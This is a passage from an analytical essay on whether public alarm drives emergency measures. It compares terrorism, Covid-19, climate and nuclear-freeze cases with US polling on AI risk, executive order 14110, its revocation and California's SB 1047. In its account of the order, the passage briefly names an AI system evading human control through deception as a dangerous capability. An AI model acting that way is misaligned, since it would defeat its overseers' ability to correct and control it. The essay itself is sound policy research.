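In a poll that ended the day before the September 11 attacks, fewer than 0.5 percent of Americans named terrorism as the country's main problem. A month later 46 percent did, according to Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010). Gallup reported at the time that the share that autumn was roughly three in four when it included related answers such as fear of war and national security. Americans could make terrorism the country's first priority without much fear for their own safety, since 56 percent said they were not too worried, or not worried at all, about becoming victims.

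They also trusted the government more that year than at any time in three decades, and 92 percent backed the invasion of Afghanistan in October, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Congress had already authorized force by then, and its members had not needed a campaign to show them that voters were paying attention.

The attention then faded much as Downs would have predicted. RealClearWorld's *U.S. views on terrorism* (2010) quotes later readings of 19 percent in September 2002 and 11 percent in September 2006, and by August 2010 the figure was 1 percent. The measures lasted longer. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, renewed the main surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2006, and extended several of them again in May 2011. Gallup later reported that mentions of terrorism stayed near 1 percent during the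 period of that last extension. The authorization of force was still law more than twenty years after the attacks. High salience may have made these powers possible, but they outlasted it because too few people cared enough to press for repeal.

#### Covid-19

The US government acted on Covid-19 before most Americans had given the disease much thought. On 31 January 2020, with fewer than ten confirmed cases in the country, it declared a public health emergency and announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Even in the first half of March, only a modest share of Americans named the virus as the country's most important problem when polled. President Donald Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, California ordered residents to stay at home six days later, and most other states followed by early April. By then, Americans named the virus more often than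 any other problem.

Support for the restrictions was broad. In a Pew Research Center survey in late March, 71 percent of respondents thought it necessary to close most businesses other than grocery stores and pharmacies, and about nine in ten thought it necessary to close schools.

People also changed their own behavior, often before anyone ordered them to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used cellphone records to count visits to more than two million businesses that spring. They compared places in the same local area that had different rules because a state or county line ran between them. Customer traffic fell by about 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only about 7 points of the drop. The comparison can't rule out that national announcements frightened people equally on both sides of the line. Even so, millions of people gave up something they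 valued because they believed the danger was real, which is stronger evidence of acceptance than a "yes" to an interviewer. Theories of the audience focus on parliaments and ministers and make little room for this kind of acceptance.

Public support for the emergency measures did not last as long as belief in the threat. Protesters were gathering at state capitols by mid-April, and masks and closures became partisan issues within months.

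#### Climate change

Climate change is the longest-running example of agreement without priority. In January 2023, Pew found that 69 percent of Americans wanted the country to take steps toward carbon neutrality by 2050. That month, 37 percent said climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which ranked it 17th of 21 issues. When Americans are asked to name the country's most important problem, only a few percent say climate or the environment.

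Resources' *Public opinion on the environment* describes something close to a permissive consensus in an earlier period. Americans agreed that they wanted a clean environment and left the means to their representatives. They wanted toxic waste sites cleaned up, for example, but "most don't have a clue about the pros and cons" of the law that paid for the cleanup.

Higher salience would not necessarily have brought more agreement. Krosnick and colleagues (2000) observe that attention to global warming before 1997 fit Downs's cycle well. They then studied the public debate leading up to the Kyoto climate conference in December 1997. Americans noticed the debate, but strong Democrats moved toward President Bill Clinton's position and strong Republicans moved away from it, so overall opinion hardly changed.

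Campaigners have nevertheless persuaded many governments to use the language of emergency. In April 2019 the protest group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in central London, and police arrested more than a thousand people. On 1 May the House of Commons approved a non-binding opposition motion declaring an "environment and climate emergency". The following month, Parliament used ordinary procedure to amend an existing climate law and commit Britain to net-zero emissions by 2050. The European Parliament declared an emergency that November, and more than 2,000 local and national authorities have also declared one. On Salter's graded test, most of these bodies accepted that there was an existential threat but conferred no new powers to deal with it.

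In the United States, President Joe Biden resisted pressure in 2022 to declare a climate emergency and relied instead on a spending law, which passed the Senate on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared a national *energy* emergency, largely to speed up fossil fuel production. The emergency statute left the decision to the president, and the one national emergency declared in this field favored the industry that climate campaigners wanted to restrict.

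#### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign had majority support and many active supporters but still failed, which suggests that passivity is not the only reason majorities fail. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote its founding document in 1980. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on both sides. Polls in 1982 found about seven in ten Americans in favor. That June, roughly a million people demonstrated in New York, in one of the largest protests the country had seen. In the fall, ten states put a freeze on the ballot, and voters in nine approved it.

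This public did far more than agree when asked, but it got no freeze. The state votes were advisory because states have no say over nuclear weapons. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149, after opponents had weakened it with amendments. The Senate set a similar proposal aside that October by 58 votes to 40. President Ronald Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage and never sought one. In 1984 he won 49 of 50 states against Walter Mondale, a Democrat who supported the freeze. In Roe's terms, the campaign had the public's moral support but lacked the formal support of the institutions that could act.

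Part of the explanation is that support for the freeze was conditional. It fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or come out ahead. The freeze was also a lower priority than the economy, which dominated the 1982 elections as unemployment passed 10 percent, so many people who voted for a freeze on the ballot could vote for its opponents on the same day. Fear of war rose in late 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but someone newly afraid of war with the Soviet Union might just as well have supported Reagan's military buildup. Greater public attention to nuclear war could help either side, because the freeze campaign presented nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity while Reagan presented the Soviet Union as a threat to the nation.

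The campaign may still have influenced policy. In April 1982 Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms talks with the Soviet Union opened that June, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives antinuclear protest much of the credit. Others give more weight to Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. If Wittner is right, a mobilized public can move a government toward a goal even if it does not get the measure it asked for.

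### Did salience come first?

The two threats that reached the top of the public's list of priorities brought extraordinary measures, and the other two did not. This fits the view that emergency measures require a public preoccupied with the danger, though the order of events only partly supports it.

The September 11 attacks made terrorism salient within hours, and Congress acted within days. Public alarm came before the measures, but voters did not have to press hesitant politicians, and the attacks could have caused both the alarm and the measures directly. In 2020 the government took its first emergency steps against COVID-19 while the salience of the virus was low. The heavier restrictions and the surge in public attention came together, and each probably reinforced the other, because closing schools and restaurants signals to people that something is seriously wrong. In both cases,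 officials had already shown they were willing to act. The nuclear freeze campaign, by contrast, had to persuade a president who opposed it, and mass protest did not change his mind.

High salience therefore seems to make drastic action safe for leaders more than it compels them to act. Leaders also choose the remedy. After 11 September, public concern about terrorism could have been met with a long police investigation, but Bush chose war.

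A more basic weakness of the comparison is that deaths, not salience, could explain the measures. Terrorism and Covid-19 were already killing Americans at home when most of the measures came, and nuclear war was not. Climate change was doing damage, but its worst effects lay in the future. The Gallup-style question cannot separate the effect of salience from that of the deaths because, as Wlezien showed, the share of people naming a problem rises when conditions get worse. The cases also differ in whether one government could act alone, how quickly the harm arrived, and how strongly business resisted, and four cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one difference. A better test would need a threat that became the public's main worry before it had hurt many people, or one that did great harm without attracting much attention.

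All four threats were also famous, so the selection is biased against emergencies that drew little public attention. Under a 1976 law, American presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies, mostly to freeze foreign assets or restrict trade. One declared during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. Few Americans could name any of them, so presidents can take some emergency measures without high public salience. But most of these orders fall mainly on foreigners, so they are weak evidence about whether a president could quietly shut down an American industry whose products voters use every day.

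## 2023: majorities accept the warning and a president uses an emergency law

The claim that AI could endanger humanity reached a wide audience in the United States in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Two public statements did much to spread it.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed. The signatories called on AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the developers could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter therefore contained both parts of a securitizing move, a threat and a measure against it, and a moratorium would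 have been extraordinary at least in content. The threat was less definite than the measure. The letter listed propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people and loss of control over civilization, so a reader could back the pause without believing that anyone's survival was at stake.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May, by contrast, named extinction as the danger but proposed no measure. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building some of the most advanced systems. In Floyd's terms, most signatories of either text could make only a securitizing request, because they had no power to act on it. The company heads could have halted their own training runs, but signing did not commit them to do so.

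The press release added that the statement "affirms growing public sentiment", since 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future. Ipsos had finished that poll two weeks before the statement appeared.

### The first polls

Pollsters began asking about the pause within days of the March letter. The polling firm YouGov (2023) questioned more than 20,000 adults on 3 April. Elsey and Moss then asked similar questions in more neutral words for Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). The May poll that the Center for AI Safety cited came from the news agency Reuters and Ipsos (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*, 2023). Rethink Priorities asked about the extinction statement in June. In August a new advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, published its first poll, which YouGov had conducted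 in July (*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*).

| Poll (2023) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults | Support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 3 April | The same | How concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat, 40% not very or not at all |
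| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | 2,444 adults | Support or oppose a pause on certain AI research, after a line from each side | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, mid-May | 4,415 adults | AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future" | 61% agree, 22% disagree |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | Agree or disagree with the extinction statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
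| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | "Slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", or speed it up | 72% slow down, 12% speed up |

In every row, more people accepted the claim or the measure than rejected it. Support also crossed party lines. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reports that 70 percent of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60 percent of Joe Biden's agreed with the Reuters/Ipsos item. On the plainest reading of the 1998 model, an audience had heard a claim about survival and accepted it.

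### How much belief in extinction the answers contain

The first doubt was about the order of YouGov's questions. The question about the end of the human race came right after the one on the pause, in which people read that technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints about this, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. This time it asked about extinction before asking about the pause, and it let people answer that AI could not possibly cause extinction. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46 percent, so the order had made little difference.

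That poll also showed how easily people say they are concerned. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. AI came fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53) and climate change (52). When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, only 43 percent were concerned. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity ought also to worry that humanity will end, so many people must have said they were concerned because the question named a specific danger.

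Elsey and Moss pointed out that "concerned" can mean thinking the event likely, thinking it would be terrible, or feeling anxious about it. They asked about likelihood and anxiety separately, and both came out much lower. About 9 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so for 50 years. In daily life, some 72 percent worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific threats listed.

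Still, if the 22 percent figure is roughly right, tens of millions of American adults gave an answer much stronger than "concerned" and had accepted the threat in the sense that the 1998 theory requires. But the figure may be wrong, because answers about extinction depend heavily on how pollsters collect them.

*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (AI Impacts, 2022, updated through 2023) includes two polls that asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction within roughly a lifetime. In March 2023 the research firm Public First asked 2,052 people about the next hundred years. The median answer was 1 percent, the third lowest of the six options offered. In June Rethink Priorities asked about the period up to 2100 and let people give any percentage. The median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent.

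The later poll's median was fifteen times as high, even though it covered a shorter period. A list of options suggests to respondents which answers are sensible, and if the list includes low numbers, people who have never thought about the matter can easily pick one. Without a list, they have to invent a figure. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the March poll came before either public statement and the June survey also contained the extinction statement. But the typical American's estimate is unlikely to have really risen fifteenfold in under three months, when reported daily worry hardly moved between April and June.

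AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's true estimates, if they have any, must be far below 15 percent, because they consider several other dangers more serious. This argument isn't conclusive, since people may be inconsistent, but it does make the 15 percent hard to take literally. In Converse's terms, many of these answers probably come from people outside the issue public. Pew's large survey that summer is consistent with this, since only a third of adults had heard or read "a lot" about AI.

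### Agreeable wording and interested sponsors

Several of the questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that favors agreement. An extreme example comes from GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, based on a survey of 4,000 Americans in January and February 2023. In that survey, 91 percent agreed that AI requires careful management and 3 percent disagreed. Most people would probably say the same of any powerful technology.

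The Reuters/Ipsos item was more demanding, but it covered only what AI's effects *could* do, so someone who thought catastrophe was a remote possibility could truthfully agree. Reuters dropped the "could" in its headline and presented respondents as believing that AI threatens humanity's future. The Center for AI Safety repeated the claim in that form two weeks later.

Three organizations polled the public on the extinction statement that summer. YouGov found 55 percent in agreement in early June, Rethink Priorities found 59 and the AI Policy Institute found 70. These majorities don't establish that people rank AI with nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed for their reasons, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common theme was that other problems should come first. About 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.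 Much of the dissent was therefore about priority. People who agreed could call AI a global priority without saying what should rank below it. Rethink Priorities cautioned that agreement with the statement might not mean support for specific policies.

In its follow-up poll, YouGov tested whether mentioning expert signatories raised support for a pause. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. Support for a six-month pause was 57 percent when the question didn't mention the open letter, 61 percent when it mentioned the letter and its 1,000 technology leaders, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. With roughly 330 people per version, differences this small could easily be chance. The wording that got 61 percent had got 69 percent in the larger poll a few days earlier, a bigger gap than any between the three versions. Support may have been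 higher in the earlier poll because news of the letter was fresher on 3 April, or because of the surrounding questions.

The choice of answers mattered more. The AI Policy Institute's 72 percent came from a question that offered only slower and faster. When Public First also offered "continue around the same pace", 39 percent chose it, 33 percent wanted to slow down and 11 percent wanted to accelerate. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a third poll, in which 49 percent thought AI development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow. Few people in any of these polls wanted AI to speed up, but a majority favored slowing down only when respondents could not say they were content with the current pace.

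The AI Policy Institute had a stake in the result. In its launch release, it described its mission as channeling how Americans feel about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It compared the 72 percent who wanted to slow down with "just 8%" who wanted to speed up. According to AI Impacts' list, the 8 percent comes from a different question, in which 82 percent preferred to go "slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments. The institute also announced that 76 percent of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Respondents had been asked how concerned they were about such a threat, and could choose from three degrees of concern but only one unconcerned answer. YouGov's own question in April had two of each, and 46 percent were concerned. The samples and wording differed too, but the uneven scale probably accounts for much of the gap.

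Nearly all these polls drew on people who had signed up to take surveys online for small rewards. Rethink Priorities paid its April respondents about 93 cents each and adjusted the results to match the adult population. Online volunteers may feel differently about technology than other people do, but polls that reached people in other ways found similar levels of worry. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll in May, 54 percent thought AI posed a danger to humanity and 31 percent thought it would benefit humanity. That summer, the Pew Research Center asked 11,201 adults, from a panel recruited through a random sample of home addresses, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. In *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023), 52 percent were more concerned and 10 percent more excited. The worry was real, though the share of people who feared extinction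 was uncertain.

### From careful management to a ban

More drastic measures had less support. Elsey and Moss found that 70 percent favored a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 21 percent opposed it. In YouGov's barest wording, 57 percent supported a six-month pause and 22 percent opposed it. When the AI Policy Institute described the pause as "legally enforced", 49 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. In the Public First poll, only 24 percent thought banning new AI research was a good idea, while 48 percent thought it was a bad one.

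The comparison is rough, because different pollsters asked about each step. Monmouth University found only 55 percent support for the same kind of federal agency in January. The Public First question also covered all new AI research, and a ban limited to the largest models might have been more popular. Still, the pattern matches Roe's account of Iraq, where more people accepted the threat than the remedy. Elsey and Moss concluded that there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions, partly because 48 percent of their respondents expected AI to do more good than harm and 31 percent expected more harm than good.

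Americans also had little trust in the institutions that might address the risk. In an Ipsos poll that June, 15 percent trusted AI developers to act responsibly, and 27 percent trusted the federal government to regulate AI. Trust matters because authorizing emergency powers means giving them to someone. In the autumn of 2001, by contrast, trust in government had been unusually high.

Less than 1 percent of Americans named AI as the most important problem in 2023, according to AI Impacts' reading of Gallup's surveys. The AI Policy Institute urged politicians to act but acknowledged in the same release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

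### Executive order 14110

In July 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary promises to test their systems for safety. Ipsos found that 71 percent of Americans wanted Congress to make the promises legally binding, but Congress passed no such law. Biden signed executive order 14110 without one on 30 October.

Most of the order instructed federal agencies to write guidance, study risks or prepare for the use of AI in government. Section 4.2, the part that bears on emergency powers, imposed duties on private companies (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Within 90 days, the secretary of commerce was to require reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large, general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to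 security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Companies had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from intruders;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them;
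- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At 10²⁰ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

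No model then on the market was known to have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. The law firm Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems. The section also did not let the government stop a training run or refuse permission for one, so it fell far short of what the March letter had asked for.

Biden relied on a more unusual legal basis for the order, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry for national defense. The order connected this law to AI by citing the need to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that the order used a Cold War defense law but also responded to worries about discrimination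 and lost jobs.

However, a president can use the Defense Production Act without declaring a national emergency, and presidents have used it often. Trump invoked it for ventilators in 2020 and Biden for infant formula in 2022. One part of the order did rely on a declared emergency, but it was one declared in 2015 over "malicious cyber-enabled activities", according to Biden's letter to the speaker of the House in The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden used that emergency to have American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. He did not declare AI itself an emergency, and neither power required him to.

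Order 14110 is therefore at most a borderline case of an extraordinary measure. Requiring companies to report is ordinary, and the procedure was exceptional mainly because it used a defense law to get safety information from a civilian industry. On Salter's graded test, the government did receive a new power. But the order's list of dangerous abilities includes evading human control and does not mention extinction, so people could accept the order without accepting the May statement.

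### The public's part in adopting it

Specialists did much of the work on the order. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, accused the research organization RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially section 4. RAND's president had said that the organization assisted the White House, and a spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz opposed the order and had reason to exaggerate RAND's role, but by either account experts and officials shaped the reporting rules. The order also listed the groups whose views agencies were to consider in carrying it out, including industry, academia, labor unions and foreign allies, but not the general public.

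Most voters supported Biden's executive order on AI when polled. In the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, a survey of 1,132 registered voters, 69 percent supported the order, including 64 percent of Republicans, and 15 percent opposed it. Ipsos, which had no stake in the matter, reported a similar result in *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, where more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favored the order's plan for safety-testing standards.

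Both polls came after Biden had signed, so they can't have influenced the decision. Polls from earlier in the year may have influenced it by giving the White House reason to think few voters would object. Public opinion would then have been a permissive consensus, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Showing a stronger influence would require officials' notes or testimony that the polls moved them, or some sign that they feared losing votes by doing nothing. Fewer than one American in a hundred named AI as the main problem, so officials had little reason to fear that.

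Formal consent was even less direct. Congress had granted the main power 73 years earlier and did not vote on its use for AI. When Biden sent Congress a letter about the cloud rules, it referred the letter to a committee and had it printed.

The order also did little to alarm people. When YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race on 20 November, 43 percent of 1,989 adults were concerned, down from 46 percent in April, and the share who were not concerned had risen from 40 to 47 percent. Unlike the closures of 2020, reporting rules for a handful of companies evidently did not convince people that the danger was serious, or too few people noticed them.

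### The revocation

The Commerce Department began to demand information from developers in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. By then, opposition to the order was organized. Cruz argued in his letter that the order would discourage innovation and protect established companies, and Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal it. The party campaigned against the order even though nearly two-thirds of Republican voters had supported it in the AI Policy Institute's poll eight months earlier.

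Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. The revocation was one line in an order that canceled 78 of Biden's directives. It was the 59th item, (ggg), according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. That July, The White House (2025) wrote in its AI Action Plan that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Some Democrats and policy groups criticized the decision. No large protests followed, and neither chamber of Congress voted to restore the reporting duties. The issue's low priority among voters is an obvious explanation, since people who had approved of the order when asked did not treat its loss as a reason to act. But the duties were also mild and the permanent rule did not yet exist, so few people had anything concrete to defend. Dozens of other revocations that day, along with new orders on immigration and other subjects, also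 competed for attention. The episode can't show how the public would have reacted to the repeal of a stronger measure that had visibly protected people.

The surveillance powers that Congress granted after September 11 lasted through years of public inattention, but the first president who opposed Biden's AI order revoked it. Part of the difference is legal. Ending a permanent statute takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, and even a provision with an expiry date stays in force if Congress quietly renews it. A president can issue or revoke an executive order without asking Congress or the voters, so Trump could remove the reporting duties that Biden had imposed. If Congress had put those duties into law, public indifference might have helped keep them in place.

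Trump later returned to the subject with a weaker measure, a June 2026 order that asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Developers are free to decline (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

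## 2024 and 2025: support for rules holds while few voters rank AI first

Public opinion had not changed when Trump revoked order 14110 in January 2025. Surveys from 2024 and 2025 found about as much worry over AI as in 2023 and large majorities in favor of rules. In those years, politicians in California and Washington decided on several measures that pollsters had also asked the public about, which allows a comparison between what people said they wanted and what they got.

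### What the public and the experts told pollsters

Pew ran the most careful of the large surveys, questioning 5,410 American adults from its address-based panel in August 2024. That autumn it surveyed 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 51 percent of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 11 percent felt more excited than concerned. Both figures had barely moved since the summer of 2023. Among the experts, 15 percent were more concerned and 47 percent more excited.

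About six in ten adults and a similar share of the experts, 56 percent, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Fifty-six percent of the experts also expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, so at least some of them want stricter rules for a technology they expect to do good.

Gallup surveyed Americans in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. Republicans favored the rules nearly as much as Democrats, at 79 and 88 percent.

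This question was tougher than most of those from 2023 because it mentioned a downside. But the downside was vague, Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and someone who cared only about stolen data could choose the same answer as someone who feared a catastrophe. In the same survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent (80 + 79 − 100) therefore wanted both the rules and the lead. A politician who loosened the rules to stay ahead of China could claim to be serving most of the same people.

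Gallup's most lopsided result is its least informative. Some 97 percent agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but those rules could come from the companies themselves. When Gallup asked who should write the rules, 54 percent chose the U.S. government and 53 percent chose companies working together.

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested whether support for AI rules holds when people hear arguments against them. It showed 1,202 adults arguments against requiring government tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or health care. Between 59 and 69 percent found those arguments convincing, but the researchers still concluded that people were more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation. Many respondents evidently saw merit on both sides, so a well-funded campaign might change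 some of their minds.

British opinion was similar. In surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 percent in late 2022 to 72 percent in late 2024.

Fear of extinction fell while support for rules stayed high. In April 2023, YouGov found 46 percent of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. By March 2025 the figure was 37 percent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). A growing belief that humanity was in danger is therefore probably not what kept support for regulation high.

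### AI's place in the 2024 election

Few pollsters measured how AI ranked among voters' concerns in the 2024 presidential election. The main national exit poll asked which of five issues had mattered most: democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration or foreign policy. Gallup asked about 22 issues that September, and AI was not among them. Pollsters tend to list the issues candidates are arguing about, so the omission suggests that AI had low salience, but voters who cared about it had no way to report that in these polls.

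Open questions avoid this problem. In Gallup's most-important-problem question, technology of any kind stayed at around 1 percent or less. Even in California, where much of the industry is based, residents named the economy, inflation and jobs as the state's top issue throughout 2024, as PPIC's *Californians’ Changing Views of Their Governor* (2025) reports. (PPIC is the Public Policy Institute of California, a nonpartisan research group.)

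### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the best early test of whether public support had any effect. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a plan for preventing mass casualties and similar disasters. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose negligence led to such harm. The bill was ordinary legislation by both tests for extraordinary measures, so if majority support could not get it enacted, it would be unlikely to get a ban enacted.

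Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 published polls. David Binder Research polled for the bill's sponsors. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) began its own series with *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a Bold Decision poll described in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). After complaints about its earlier wording, AIPI wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at the Mercatus Center, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

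| Poll (2024) | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm; an argument from each side | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | A new state agency; fines of tens of millions for "small startup companies"; firms might leave California | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits; an argument from each side | 62% | 25% |

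The sponsors' poll in May had found 77 percent support, according to The American Prospect. The magazine also obtained the full wording of the Chamber's poll, which showed that Bold Decision had also told people, just before asking about the bill, that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California. Wiener complained that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". This was fair, since few small startups spend $100 million training a model. But the sponsors' wording was also favorable to their side. It described a requirement few people would oppose, that companies add "reasonable safeguards" if tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons.

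The joint poll is the most trustworthy because each side could veto the other's attempts to slant it. It surveyed 1,018 likely voters, and supporters led in every party. Their lead shrank as respondents learned more about the dispute. After further arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the poll listed well-known people and groups on each side, the split was 48 to 33. Majority support for the bill was therefore real but not very firm. None of these results show whether anyone would have changed their vote over the bill.

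The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate then accepted the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9 (CalChamber, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He said it could therefore give people "a false sense of security". He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The message does not mention what voters thought of the bill.

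The opponents had worked hard to reach the governor. The American Prospect reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with personal ties to Newsom, and the startup investor Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first time. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed it. Some of the bill's supporters gave their account anonymously in *SB 1047 our side of the story*, on the sympathetic blog Astral Codex Ten. They thought they had lost to wealthy donors who had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement had barely existed that long.

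This resembles Culpepper's quiet politics, in which business does well because voters are not paying attention. The evidence doesn't prove that lobbying decided the matter, because Newsom may have believed his stated reasons. The bill's supporters were organized too. Three advocacy groups had sponsored it, the actors' union and Elon Musk endorsed it, and the AI company Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Public opinion may have made it easier for legislators to vote yes, but supporters also had to win over Newsom, who could refuse at little risk.

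The veto does not seem to have hurt Newsom politically. PPIC's *Californians and Their Government* (2024) shows that 49 percent of California adults approved of his performance just before it. In later PPIC surveys, the figure was 44 percent in October and 52 percent the following February. The October drop was not much larger than chance could produce between two such polls, and it came in the middle of a presidential campaign, after Newsom had decided on hundreds of other bills. PPIC attributed the recovery to the response to the Los Angeles wildfires, a better state budget and the end of the election season. Newsom also could not run for governor again, which limited what angry voters could do.

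Legislators did not try to override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate's last vote met that threshold, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the 54 required.

### Congress and the ban on state AI laws

In 2025, supporters of regulation faced the risk that Congress would block AI laws that states had already passed. About 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). That May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws to Trump's large tax and spending bill, and the House passed the bill by one vote.

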